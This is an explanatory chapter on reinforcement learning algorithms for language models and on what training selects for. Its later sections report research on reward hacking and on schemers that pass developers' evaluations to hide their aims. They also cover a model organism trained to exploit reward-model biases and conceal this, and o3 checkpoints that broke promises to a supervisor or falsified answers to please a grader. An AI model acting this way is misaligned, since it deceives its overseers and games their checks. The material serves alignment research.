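The mean of the four scores is 1.0. Using it as the baseline gives advantages of +1 for A, 0 for B, and −0.5 each for C and D. Training now raises the probability of A and lowers the probabilities of C and D, and B has no effect.

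Suppose these four were the only possible summaries and each had a probability of 25%. If a small training step added a tenth of each summary's advantage to its log-probability, and the probabilities were then rescaled to sum to 100%, A would rise to 27.6%, B would stay at about 25%, and C and D would each fall to 23.7%. Training repeats such steps hundreds or thousands of times, usually on different prompts.

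B's advantage depends on the other summaries in its group. It would be +0.375 if the other three each scored 0.5, and −0.75 if they each scored 2.0. As the policy improves, training can therefore start to suppress the kind of summary it used to promote.

### Taking the baseline from the group

The group mean includes A's own score, so a high score for A raises the baseline that A has to beat. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this by comparing each answer with the average of the others:

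advantage of answer i = r_i − (average score of the other answers)

For A, the other scores average 0.67, which leaves an advantage of +1.33. B gets 0, and C and D get −0.67. All the advantages are 4/3 as large as before, so the direction of the update is the same. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that RLOO gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage and saves memory because it needs no extra model for the baseline.

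Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It keeps the ordinary group mean and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) writes the advantage as

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + δ)

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.61, so A gets +1.63, B gets 0, and C and D get −0.82.

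| Weight on each summary | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group mean as baseline | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| RLOO | +1.33 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If the summaries had scored 1.10, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95, the GRPO advantages would be the same. A small difference in scores can therefore count as much as a large one. This is a concern because much of a small difference may be noise.

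The division also changes how much weight each prompt gets. If a policy attempts a mathematics problem eight times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, but if four are correct, each correct attempt gets only +1. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division so that groups with mostly right or mostly wrong answers don't get this extra weight. The drawback is that hard problems the policy solved only once then give a weaker signal, and it may have the most to learn from those.

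If all four summaries scored 1.0, every advantage would be zero and the scores would produce no update, although a KL penalty could still pull the policy toward the reference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls this GRPO's "one blind spot". Such ties are common with right-or-wrong scores, because the policy solves some problems every time and others never. Many developers therefore test the problems before training and keep those the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. The training setup in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) samples again when all eight answers in a group score the same. A learned reward model seldom produces exact ties, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is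 slow when its scores barely vary.

### Proximal policy optimization

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adds a value model and a limit on the size of each update.

The value model is another large network. After each token, it predicts the score that the finished answer will receive. Suppose it predicts 1.0 before A begins and 1.6 after the words "first ever date" appear. Those words then get credit for the rise of 0.6. PPO usually blends predictions from several later points in the answer, because any single prediction can be wrong.

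The limit matters when developers take several training steps on the same batch. After one step, the policy is no longer quite the policy that wrote the summaries. PPO tracks the change through a ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it, and maximizes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here A is the token's advantage, and the clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage stops contributing to that batch's updates once its probability rises above 0.12. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08.

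GRPO usually includes the same limit, which restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 1% stops gaining at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 to give unlikely tokens more room. MiniMax-M1, an open-weight model from 2025, was trained with CISPO, which caps the ratio but still lets every token contribute to the update.

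If developers take only one step per batch, the ratio is always 1 and the limit never applies. PPO then reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with a learned baseline. Lambert says taking one step is common with language models, though not universal. The Tülu 3 team took four steps per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

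PPO needs a lot of memory, since the policy, reference policy, reward model and value model can all be large networks. *Back to Basics* (2024) argued that a pretrained language model doesn't need such a complex method. In its experiments, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO on every dataset and model tested. Value models may still be useful, though. Lambert points to VAPO, a later method that trains the value model more carefully and has shown promise against GRPO.

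All these formulas assume that the rollouts come from the current policy, which is often only roughly true. Reasoning models can write more than 100,000 tokens for one problem, and waiting for the longest answer leaves processors idle. Developers therefore let some processors generate answers while others update the policy, so training uses answers from a slightly older policy. Several open-source tools correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one, with a cap on the weight.

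Stale rollouts also undermine the argument for the baseline, because ∇ln π averages to zero only over the current policy's answers. With older answers, a leftover term moves the parameters in a direction unrelated to which tokens led to higher scores. A recent method, score centering, estimates this term and subtracts it. Lambert reports that many leading labs have quietly adopted it.

### Which recipes use which method

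GRPO has become very popular since DeepSeek used it for its reasoning models, often with scores from a program instead of a reward model.

| Model | Method | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | PPO | Reward model trained on human rankings |
| Llama 2 Chat (2023) | Rejection sampling | Reward model |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | PPO | Checks for correct answers |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | GRPO | Rules for accuracy and format |
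| Mellum 2 (2026) | Variant of GRPO | Programs that check each answer |
| Beam (2026) | GRPO | Language model that compares answers |

The table lists only one stage of each recipe, and most developers combine several. Some companies use less common algorithms, such as the contrastive policy gradient that Cohere used for its Command A model.

Developers who avoid reward models in these runs mostly cite reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without doing the task well. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's report as saying that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a related reason, that noise from a learned reward model could dominate the updates. A program could check the answer to every prompt in Mellum 2's reinforcement learning, but it could not check a summary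 of the beach post in the same way.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to use GRPO without that option. The developers used a language model as the judge and tried several ways of turning its judgments into rewards. When it scored answers one at a time, the scores for each group fell within about a quarter of the available range. When they used its numerical confidence that one answer was better, answers that were only marginally better earned nearly the maximum reward. Verdicts on pairs of answers worked best. The developers also subtracted a penalty for length because the judge preferred longer answers.

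The first version of the Beam recipe improved early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The second leveled off early, and the final version kept improving throughout training. The final version was predicted to win 56.5% of comparisons with the model GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. Whether a learned judge is safe to optimize against therefore depends on the rest of the recipe as well as the update rule.

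### One score for every token

RLOO and GRPO give a whole answer one advantage, but the policy writes one token at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln π(y|x) = ln π(y₁|x) + ln π(y₂|x, y₁) + …

Multiplying the sum by the advantage gives every token the same weight. With the group-mean baseline, the words about the man's nerves in summary A get a weight of +1, and so do "the", "and" and every comma. If A ends with an exclamation mark, that also gets +1, even if it had no effect on the reward model's score.

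Over many rollouts, much of this misplaced credit cancels out. If exclamation marks appear equally often in good and bad summaries, training pushes their probability up and down about equally. The effects don't cancel if exclamation marks tend to appear with something the reward model scores highly. For example, the summaries that mention the man's nerves might also use more exclamation marks. Training then makes both more likely, at least until the policy also samples summaries that mention his nerves without exclamation marks and these score just as well.

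*A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of how language models can learn from their own outputs, lists this *credit assignment* problem as one of GRPO's two main limitations. PPO's value model can help by giving different tokens different advantages, if its predictions are accurate.

Another option is a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that DeepSeek tried this and gave it up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and because the step scores were also open to reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it surprising that scoring only the outcome was enough for DeepSeek-R1, given its long chains of reasoning. Crude credit assignment can evidently work when there are enough rollouts and the final score is reliable, but a reward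 model's score for a summary is much less reliable than a check on a mathematical answer.

Developers also have to decide how to weight the tokens of answers that differ in length. Standard GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so that every answer counts equally. In Lambert's example, each token in a four-token answer gets a weight of 0.25, and each token in a seven-token answer gets 0.14. A long bad answer is therefore penalized less per token than a short bad one, which can make the policy wordier. Some developers divide by a fixed length instead, which gives every token the same weight.

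### Where the updates lead

PPO and RLOO usually subtract the KL penalty from the score, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss as a separate term. Many recent recipes for reasoning models leave out the penalty, because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model and developers want the policy to explore further.

With the penalty, the quantity to maximize for each prompt is

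Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − λ · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Since r equals λ · ln exp(r/λ), both terms in the brackets fit under one logarithm:

−λ · Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ))]

Dividing the product π_ref · exp(r/λ) by Z(x), its total over all answers, gives the formula that Rafailov and colleagues started from:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The quantity to maximize then becomes

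λ · ln Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose again that A, B, C and D are the only possible summaries and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 25%. With λ = 1, the ideal policy gives A 55%, B 20%, and C and D 12% each. With λ = 0.5, A gets 81%. With InstructGPT's λ of 0.02, A would be e^50 times as likely as B, so the ideal policy would almost always write A. Training follows the slope toward the ideal policy but may stop far short of it, so the final policy depends on the length of the run as well as on λ.

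Best-of-n depends only on how the answers rank. A would win just as surely with a score of 1.01, but the exponential formula would then favor it only slightly over B. The two rules agree exactly if an answer's score equals ln u and λ is 1/(n − 1), because exp((n − 1) · ln u) is u^(n−1). Soft best-of-n is a compromise that draws n answers and picks one at random, weighting each by exp(r/λ). With λ = 1, it would return A 55% of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method's distribution approaches the ideal policy as n grows, with the remaining KL divergence shrinking in proportion to 1/n.

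In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement in score. Some of the policy's movement can have no effect on the score. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of selection under the two methods, which matters when measuring how the gold reward changes as the policy drifts.

### The limit set by sampling

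Every update is a weighted sum of ∇ln π(y|x) over answers the policy produced. Updates therefore don't directly change the probability of a summary that mentions the cycling until the policy samples one.

How often this happens depends on how rare the answer is. If the policy mentions the cycling in one summary out of 1,000, a group of eight has a 0.8% chance of including one. A general habit has more chances to appear because it can show up on any prompt. A habit that appears in one answer out of 1,000 would turn up about 256 times in InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes. One that appears in one answer out of a million would probably never turn up.

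The limit is less strict than it sounds, partly because the same parameters produce every answer. Making the policy more likely to mention nerves in one summary can also make it more likely to mention feelings in summaries it has never written. Training can also produce combinations that the policy never sampled at the start. Suppose summaries mention the first date, the nerves and the cycling independently of one another, each 10% of the time. Only one in 1,000 mentions all three. If training raises each rate to 80%, just over half will mention all three.

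When a useful answer is too rare to sample, developers can add examples of it to the supervised fine-tuning that comes first.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the trained policy solves it in 80%. The reference policy would have an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, so it could already find the solution. Stronger evidence of a new ability would be a problem that the trained policy solves regularly and the reference policy fails to solve in thousands of attempts.

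Much of what developers report fits the view that training mostly reweights behaviors the starting model already has. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as taking behaviors that seldom worked in the starting model and making them robust. Choosing training problems that the starting model sometimes solves relies on the same idea. Several groups have also found that this training became practical only with leading models from about 2024 onward, which suggests that the starting model must already have some ability.

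How quickly a policy improves during reinforcement learning depends partly on the starting model. The Beam developers rewrote the reasoning examples used for supervised fine-tuning to be more concise and less formulaic. The new starting model scored no better than the old one, but it improved much faster under identical reinforcement learning, apparently because it gave training better material to select from.

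Some evidence points the other way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* credits reinforcement learning with leading models to good answers beyond those in their fine-tuning data. This novelty is fairly weak, since a pretrained model can write a great deal that its fine-tuning data doesn't contain. Lambert gives stronger evidence, describing long training runs that can return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, each time sampling from a policy that earlier updates have changed, with gains that carry over to new questions and some new domains.

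Reweighting probably describes most of the policy's change well in a fairly short run with a KL penalty, like InstructGPT's. It describes long runs without a penalty less well, because the policy can drift much further.

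## What is being selected: answers, habits or motives

RLHF usually updates a single network, so the reward model does not choose among competing variants of a policy. The same parameters produced all four summaries of the beach post, including the flat ones and the best one, and a low score for one summary does not eliminate a policy.

Selection can act on the answers, on the tendencies in the network that produce them, and on the saved versions of the policy, or *checkpoints*, that developers keep or discard. A developer can know exactly which answers scored well without knowing whether training has strengthened a narrow habit or something closer to a motive.

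### One network instead of a population

Some algorithms literally select among networks. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe genetic algorithms that score a population of networks on a task and create the next generation by adding random noise to the weights of only the best performers. These algorithms can learn complex tasks about as well as gradient descent, the method used in ordinary training.

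A genetic algorithm keeps or discards whole networks, so a useless habit survives if its network does well overall. A policy gradient can strengthen one habit and weaken another in the same network. It also doesn't require random changes to the parameters.

The comparison with evolution works much better for the answers themselves. The small training step that raised summary A's probability from 25% to 27.6% followed the replicator equation, which population biologists also use. In that equation, a type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. The match is exact only if each answer's probability can change on its own, which it can't in a neural network.

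*Genes did misalignment first*, which defends the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent, cites Oly Sourbut's conditions under which the two processes turn the same inputs into the same outputs. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) argues that breeding is the better comparison because breeders shape their animals' environment, much as developers choose the training text. RLHF fits that comparison especially well because the developer also builds the reward model that judges the outputs.

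### How a tendency gains influence

After an update, the summaries used to compute it no longer matter. Only the slightly changed parameters remain, so anything that lasts has to be a tendency to write in certain ways.

Suppose that some tendency, such as attending to the writer's feelings, is active in a fraction p of the policy's rollouts. Let a be the average score when it is active and b the average score when it isn't. The policy's average score is then

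J = p · a + (1 − p) · b

If training could adjust the log-odds of the tendency directly, the slope of J would be

p · (1 − p) · (a − b)

The tendency therefore grows whenever a is larger than b, but a rare tendency grows slowly at first even if it scores well. With a gap of one point, the slope is 0.25 for a tendency active in half of rollouts, but only about 0.01 for one active in 1%.

The formula has no term for why the tendency raises the score. A policy might mention the man's nerves because it tracks what matters to the writer, because it repeats any emotional word in a post, or because it has learned what its grader scores highly. If all three lead to the same summaries, the scores are the same, and training strengthens whichever one produced the summaries.

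### Turner's argument about reward

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) was a reply to people who expected very capable systems to pursue their reward signal for its own sake. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as a system that would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward.

Turner gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a trash can. At that moment the network is probably processing trash and arm movements, so the update strengthens computations such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it." Turner says reward "chisels" these computations into the network. The AI may later learn that the button causes the updates, but no earlier update strengthened a decision aimed at the button, so Turner saw no reason for the AI to start pressing it itself. An AI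 that cared about trash might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the AI to care about something else.

Turner accepted that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but denied that these systems must therefore want reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably comes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as strongly as it favors seeking reward.

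Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replied that these theorems assume exhaustive exploration, which no real system carries out. Language model training is one example, because it is limited to the responses the model samples.

But if the scores don't distinguish a reward optimizer from an agent that likes red objects, they don't select against the reward optimizer either. The outcome then depends on which tendencies the agent already has for training to strengthen. A pretrained language model differs a good deal from the trash collector in this respect, because it has been trained on text about rewards and graders before its first rollout. Turner's argument concerned policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, and the essay left open what happens when training starts from such a model.

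In December 2025, Turner gave up part of the argument, the claim that a system couldn't come to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. Turner also rated reward optimization as more likely than in 2022, but still predicted that standard training would not spontaneously produce a system that tries to manipulate the reward signal itself. Models often find unintended solutions that score well, but Turner counts this as a different behavior.

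### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) tried to fit the competing predictions into one framework. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, any computation inside the network that affects its actions. Training selects a pattern when it gives that pattern more influence.

They suggest that KL divergence could measure this influence. Suppose a policy mentions the man's nerves in 80% of its summaries, but only in 50% after researchers disable a certain circuit. If we count only whether a summary mentions the nerves, the circuit's influence on this prompt is

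0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats.

A pattern counts as a motivation if it favors actions it predicts will lead to some result. The term describes behavior, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim that any part of the network looks like a desire.

A causal graph of a coding agent can help predict which patterns behind its actions gain influence. The agent's reward is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model, and its actions affect both. Higher reward gives more influence to the patterns behind those actions, and this influence carries over into deployment, where it has further effects on the world. An agent that only wants to pass correct tests won't earn the maximum reward, because it could get more by also passing faulty tests and raising its reward model score.

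Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected, such as influence in deployment.
- *Schemers* want something that deployment would help them get, so they earn reward as a means. The usual example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run and behaves well until developers release it.
- *Optimal kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behavior. The coding agent might have one drive to pass tests and another to write the sort of explanation its reward model likes.

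Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* excludes rote habits, such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests, from fitness-seeking and treats them as reward hacking.

Reward-seekers, schemers and kludges can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test," in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the behavior out of it. A schemer, which seeks influence in deployment, refuses the offer in order to hide its aims. Mallen and Shlegeris worry most about schemers because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A kludge may go on behaving much as it did in training, but this depends on its mixture of motives.

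The kludge is probably the most relevant case for RLHF. Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers might use only a few reward functions, such as one fixed reward model plus some tests, and that one motive for each could then be enough to get the maximum reward. A chat policy that faces the same reward model on every prompt may need only a motive to produce whatever that model scores highly. General motives have an advantage when training keeps presenting unfamiliar tasks, because an AI that can already work out what would score well doesn't have to learn a new habit for each one.

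### Priors and objections

When several motives earn the same reward, which one a model ends up with depends more on its starting point. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their account of selection to Bayesian inference, where selection is the evidence and everything else is the prior. Pretraining is a large part of that prior. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some reward hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

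Other parts of the prior favor different outcomes. Many possible long-term goals would all lead to scheming, so counting goals favors schemers. A bias toward speed favors kludges, since a habit suited to one context takes less reasoning than a plan. The motives developers intend may be favored because training makes them prominent. One reader objected that counting arguments are invalid without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, because the number of conceivable goals is weak evidence about which ones training is likely to produce.

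Chance events during training may matter too. If an AI tries a crude reward hack early on and is penalized, it may never try a subtler version that would have scored well. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model won't be much help if motives depend heavily on such events.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, objected that the essay leaves out reflection, since a capable AI might think about its own motives and revise them. Other readers found the basic concepts confusing. One took "influence through deployment" to suggest a desire for power, but it only means that a pattern still affects the AI's behavior after release.

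In a clarification published in May 2026, Mallen accepted Habryka's point and allowed that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. Mallen also explained why it matters which motive an AI has, even when they all produce the same behavior in training. An AI that hacks tests out of narrow habits is unlikely to invent new strategies, while a competent reward-seeker has an incentive to find new ways of getting reward as they become available.

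### A model trained to exploit supposed biases

Early in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. It was a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

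Sheshadri and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rewarding movie recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then sampled several answers to each prompt, using instructions that drew out the biased behavior to different degrees. A classifier scored each answer by counting the biases that were relevant to the prompt and present in the answer. Finally, they paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

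To test generalization, the researchers held out five of the 51 biases used at this stage and removed every example in which any of the five was relevant or present. DPO made the model exploit both the 46 trained biases and the five held-out ones more often. The model had earlier been trained on text saying that reward models score all 51 highly, so rewarding the 46 seems to have strengthened a general tendency to do what reward models score highly, rather than only 46 separate habits.

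Some evidence from inside the model suggests a shared cause. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, and found one feature that was active when the model recommended movies, added decimal places or urged people to vote. The feature was also active on the documents describing the biases, but it responded to chemistry and other technical text too, so it isn't a clean marker of a single motive.

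A model fine-tuned only on high-scoring answers did not generalize to the held-out biases in the same way as the model trained with DPO. One plausible reason is that DPO contrasts good and bad answers to the same prompt, which isolates what separates them, while ordinary fine-tuning also teaches everything else in the good answers. If so, rejection sampling, which trains only on high-scoring answers, may be less likely to instill a general motive than methods that also lower the probability of low-scoring answers.

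Asking the model about its aims wasn't a reliable check. At first, an automated questioner could get it to admit that it was exploiting reward model biases. In the last stage of training, Sheshadri and colleagues taught it to resist such questions, and after that it almost never confessed.

The reward in this experiment was the classifier's count and involved no human preferences. The model also learned in advance, from the documents, what reward models supposedly score highly, which a policy in ordinary RLHF would have to infer. So the experiment is good evidence that training can instill a motive to please reward models, but weak evidence about how often RLHF does so by accident.

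### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a similar motive in a model that nobody had built to have one. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. To measure this, they changed those beliefs and checked whether the behavior changed.

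They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of synthetic documents about a world in which OpenAI's automated code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. They gave a second copy documents with the preferences reversed. The conflict between grader and users is important. A model that learned only that the grader likes comprehensions might reasonably conclude that users like them too, and write them to please the users. For any feature f, the measure is

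gap = (rate of f when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations, using log-odds so that features with very high or low starting rates would count fairly. The gap in the grader's favor grew over the run. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

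They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
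|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before this fine-tuning, so it did not learn to lie from the documents. It became honest when the documents described honesty as the behavior that gets rewarded. A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

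A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes an example from a late checkpoint. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Two checks support the method. Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known party, and the measure mostly identified the right party. The exception was the version meant to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested two models that had learned to edit the unit tests that scored them when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points for the reward hacker based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original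 model. For the hacker based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to hack seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

The main results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The rise could also occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better or remember them more often, but the team found that these explanations didn't account for it. The smaller changes in the conflicts without a grader are also evidence against them.

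The study's implications for preference-trained reward models are less clear. Unit tests supplied the reward for Redwood's hackers, and the grader in the documents was an automated code grader. Neither is a reward model trained on human choices. Højmark and colleagues count such a reward model as a grader and suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversations. But a coding task often contains clues about how it will be graded, such as visible tests, while a request to summarize the beach post doesn't. Without such clues, habits of style are probably easier to learn than a motive aimed at the grader.

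A direct test would be to give a chat model documents in which its reward model gives high scores to flattery and users dislike it, then compare the gap before and after RLHF. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said the method could be used to study sycophancy, but the team had not explored such uses much.

### Choosing among checkpoints

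A reward model literally acts as a selection filter when developers use it to decide which version of a model to keep. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, using reward model scores to choose the final supervised model.

Developers also judge models by signals that training didn't use. Mallen and Shlegeris mention evaluations, interpretability tools and talking to the model. These signals can act as a second filter. A policy that has learned to flatter its reward model may fail a test for flattery, and the developers may then discard it or change the training.

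Repeated testing under the second filter could favor competent schemers if developers can't recognize them. A schemer wants developers to deploy it, so it has a reason to pass their inspections, while a reward-seeker may give itself away in an honest test. This argument is about incentives, and Mallen and Shlegeris give no example of a developer keeping a model for this reason. It also assumes the AI can reliably tell when someone is testing it.

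Choosing once among checkpoints is fairly weak selection. Picking one of eight can make a given kind of policy at most eight times as likely as a random pick would, and checkpoints from the same run may hardly differ. Selection becomes much stronger if developers keep retraining a model until it passes the same evaluations. The model may then learn to behave well specifically in evaluations, or get better at noticing them, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

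## Deciding how hard to optimize against the score

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is good (true quality 0.9), B is mediocre (0.6) and C is poor (0.4). The reference policy writes A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 if the answer has a spurious feature, such as an authoritative tone. Only C has that feature, so A scores 0.54, B 0.36 and C 0.64. This example is adapted from Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*.

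The ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger selection:

| | A | B | C | Average score | Average quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| λ = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| λ = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

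At λ = 0.1, A has taken probability mostly from B, and quality has improved. As λ falls further, B has little probability left to lose, and C eventually becomes the most likely. C scores only 0.10 points higher than A and starts out 24.5 times less likely, so it doesn't overtake A until exp(0.10/λ) exceeds 24.5, at a λ of about 0.031. The average score rises all the way down the table, so a developer watching only the score would see steady progress.

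An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem too. On pairs of different answers from the reference policy, this reward model picks the better one 92% of the time, because C seldom appears. Gans proves more generally that a smaller λ amplifies the spurious part of the score. He recommends a larger λ when developers can't instead sample several answers after training and choose among them.

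### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this pattern in 2022. Every point on the curve needs many labels, which would have been too expensive to collect from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one this model scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

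One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the smallest proxies still ranked sensible answers highest. A 12-million-parameter proxy's top answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the same proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which had a slightly better gold score than the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

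Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R the gain in gold reward over that policy. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

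For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or an n of about 150.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β · ln d − β. It reaches zero at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

where the gain is β times d. The gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Relative to where it peaks, reinforcement learning therefore declines more slowly than best-of-n.

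Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of that size. With a smaller β, the gold score peaks higher and after more optimization.

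Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced its decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but collecting four times as much did. Weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

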